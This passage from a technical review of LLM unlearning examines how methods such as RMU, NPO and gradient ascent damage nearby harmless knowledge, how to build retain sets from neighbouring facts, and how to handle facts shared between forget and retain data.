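To find related knowledge that the unlearned model had lost by mistake, they had a language model write harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. For example, if a Harry Potter passage mentioned an owl, a question might ask how owls hunt at night.

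To find holes further away, they used reinforcement learning. A copy of Llama-2-7B writes a question $q$, the unlearned model gives a response $r$, and a judge model assigns the reward

$$J(q,r)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } q \text{ is invalid}\\ 10 & \text{if } q \text{ is valid and } r \text{ is gibberish}\\ c(q,r) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $c$ runs from 0 to 9 and is higher for worse responses. The question writer also earns a bonus for variety. The team kept the questions that scored 10, then used GPT-4o mini to remove invalid ones and ones that overlapped with the forget set. A last step thinned out near-duplicates.

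They tested four unlearned models. The RMU model had unlearned biosecurity, and the other three had unlearned harmful answers about topics such as drugs and weapons. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant replies. The table shows the share of questions that received the lowest quality score, 1 out of 10, after unlearning. Before unlearning, the share was never above 1%.

| Method | Near questions | Far questions | MMLU before | MMLU after |
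|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5 | 51.2 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5 | 51.6 |
| NPO + training on the retain set | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5 | 57.4 |

The study's headline figure of 98.7% represents 74 of 75 questions. The search had kept only questions that had already produced gibberish, so a figure near 100% was expected. It proves that the holes exist, but not how common they are. The near questions are a better guide to that because nobody selected them for failure. With RMU, 48 of 105 got the lowest score, while MMLU fell by about one point.

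"Far" is also a loose description for RMU. The near and far questions had the same diversity score, and Ko and colleagues suspect that the search stayed close to the forgotten subject. One failed question asked how virology relates to other sciences.

The definition may also exclude some unintended losses. For RMU, filtering removed 895 of the 1,000 near questions, which Ko and colleagues attribute to the large amount of harmless text in the biomedical papers. A synthetic textbook would make this worse. If it has a chapter on hand washing, the filter counts every lost fact about hand washing as intended. Developers who reuse the method should compare the questions with the unlearning request instead of the forget set.

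Restoring the lost knowledge afterwards also brought back harmful responses. Fine-tuning the LLMU model on the questions it had failed raised its near score from 3.5 to 7.5, slightly above the original 7.3, but 10% of its responses to the forgotten prompts were harmful again. A gentler repair, which moved its predictions closer to the original model's, brought back harmful responses to 90% of those prompts.

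Adding the questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning kept harmful responses at zero. The share of near questions with the lowest score first fell from 38.5% to 8.1%, then rose to 65.2% in the second round and ended at 27.6% in the third. It varied this much although 100 near questions stayed in the retain set throughout. A developer should therefore test for nearby losses after every run, even if an earlier run did well. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar losses in models that also process images.

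### Harmless questions next to forgotten material

A model can keep a fact and still fail to give it when the prompt mentions the unlearned subject. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, asked a model which pigment makes plants green. After unlearning with RMU, the model correctly answered chlorophyll, but it produced gibberish when a preface mentioned biosecurity. The RMU model scored 56.4% on ordinary MMLU questions and 29.4% when a WMDP question came first.

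Related words in a harmless prompt can trigger the disruption that RMU causes on forget text. Ling and colleagues move activations towards nearby ones from the retain set, rather than in a random direction as RMU does. Their model scored 56.6% on ordinary questions and 43.0% when the WMDP question was placed in front. The contents of the retain set matter more with this approach because they determine where the activations end up.

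*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with a term from the forget data. Accuracy after RMU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while accuracy after gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB changed by less than two points.

They also joined a Harry Potter question to one about another fiction series, such as *His Dark Materials*. The overlap between the unlearned model's response and the original model's answer to the second question fell by about half, for example from 0.31 to 0.14 with gradient ascent. However, Hu and colleagues don't report this score for the original model on the joined questions, and asking two questions at once may lower any model's score.

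### Building a retain set from permitted neighbours

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) built retain and test questions at 16 levels of closeness to the target. For the Challenger disaster, the closest questions cover other facts about the same space shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. More distant levels cover the Columbia disaster, then other accidents and missions. They also added questions worded like the forget questions, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, and questions that share a term with them, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep.

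They first unlearned the disaster from Llama-3.2-3B with a simpler retain set, which covered related topics but no other facts about the shuttle. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

| Method | General knowledge | Same wording | Shared term | Closest facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 36 | 70 | 44 |
| Gradient difference | 64 | 6 | 42 | 0 |
| NPO | 85 | 26 | 58 | 16 |
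| RMU | 84 | 34 | 56 | 0 |

NPO and RMU hardly affected general knowledge, but the model lost most or all of the closest facts.

Training on the full set of question types raised the average retain score from 23.8% to 45.2% with gradient difference and from 46.9% to 49.8% with RMU, compared with 51.1% before unlearning. With NPO it fell slightly, from 40.8% to 39.8%. Forgetting also improved, except with RMU, but the gain may have come from the reversed questions in the new forget set. So close retain data did not reteach the target here, as Li and colleagues' experience with biology papers suggested it might, possibly because Peleg and colleagues checked individual facts, whereas a general biology paper can easily contain some of the target knowledge.

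Retain data close to the forgotten topics reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on the closest facts fell from 44.0% to 17.3% with gradient difference and to 24.0% with NPO after it unlearned four topics in turn with the full data. With both methods, its MMLU score stayed within one point of the original 58.0%.

The wording of test questions deserves as much attention as their subject. *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (Chang and Lee, 2025) found that performance dropped most on questions with sentence structures similar to those in the forget set. Using such questions as retain data preserved performance on other kinds of questions about as well as the alternatives did, or better.

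A retain set for Harry Potter could include all these kinds of question:

| Kind | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same author | What pen name does J. K. Rowling use for her crime novels? | Robert Galbraith |
| Real thing that appears in the novels | Which London station is next to St Pancras? | King's Cross |
| Similar fiction | What is Lyra's dæmon called in *His Dark Materials*? | Pantalaimon |
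| Same wording as "Who killed Dumbledore?" | Who killed Hamlet's father? | Claudius |
| Shared term | Which rabbit made Beatrix Potter famous? | Peter Rabbit |
| General knowledge | What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra |

A language model can write these questions from the seeds that developers rejected for the forget set. The original model should answer each question consistently, and the answer should require no knowledge of the novels. The target model's own answers make good training targets. In Peleg and colleagues' first experiment, methods that kept the model's predictions close to the original ones did less damage than methods that trained on the retain answers.

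Developers should keep some whole topics for testing. Peleg and colleagues did this only for their most distant levels, so their test questions at closer levels come from topics the model had trained on. For Harry Potter, a developer could train on *His Dark Materials* and test on Narnia. Using a different model to word the test questions, as Peleg and colleagues did, prevents the unlearned model from succeeding just because the phrasing is familiar.

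The retain set may need to be much larger than the forget set. The dataset in *Opt-Out* (2024) has 15,651 forget samples about 20 people and 90,954 retain samples about 144 related entities, a ratio of nearly six to one. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* combines neighbouring data, such as harmless academic text for WMDP, with WikiText. Using both is a sensible default, since neighbouring text alone would not protect the model's knowledge of distant subjects.

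### Facts that belong to both sets

Some facts appear in both the forget and the retain data, including about a third of those that Jiang and colleagues extracted from MUSE's forget sets. If the same passage appears equally often in both sets, gradient difference with a weight of $\lambda$ on the retain loss gives it a combined gradient of

$$-\nabla\ell(x)+\lambda\nabla\ell(x)=(\lambda-1)\nabla\ell(x)$$

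When $\lambda$ is 1, the terms cancel and the model neither forgets nor relearns the passage. When $\lambda$ is larger, unlearning strengthens the model's memory of the passage. If the terms contain different wordings of the same fact, they cancel only partly, so the result is hard to predict.

*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 120 fictitious professors described in five documents. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 that appear nowhere else. When asked to forget one document, the model should lose that document's 12 professors and keep the shared 60. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones.

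| Model | Only in the forgotten document | Shared | Only in the retained documents | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient difference | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |

Jeung and colleagues stopped each run once the score for retained-only facts fell below 70, which partly explains the low scores in that column. The scores for shared facts are more informative. Compared with the reference, they fell by a larger percentage than the retained-only scores with eight of the nine methods tested, and by about the same percentage with RMU. Four retained documents state every shared fact, yet the shared score fell by about a third even with gradient difference, which trains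 on those documents.

How to handle an overlapping fact depends on the reason for the request. If a publisher wants one news article removed, facts that other sources report should stay, so the developer can delete them from the forget set and add reworded versions to the retain set. If a person wants an address removed, it should go wherever it appears, so the developer must delete it from the retain set. The same applies to a request to forget everything about Harry Potter. WikiText may well contain articles about the novels, so it is worth searching for the seed names before training.

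Other cases need a person to decide. "At which London station can visitors photograph a luggage trolley disappearing into a wall?" is a question about King's Cross, but the trolley is there because of Harry Potter. Doubtful items like this are best left out of both training sets and scored separately, so they don't count as either failed forgetting or accidental damage.
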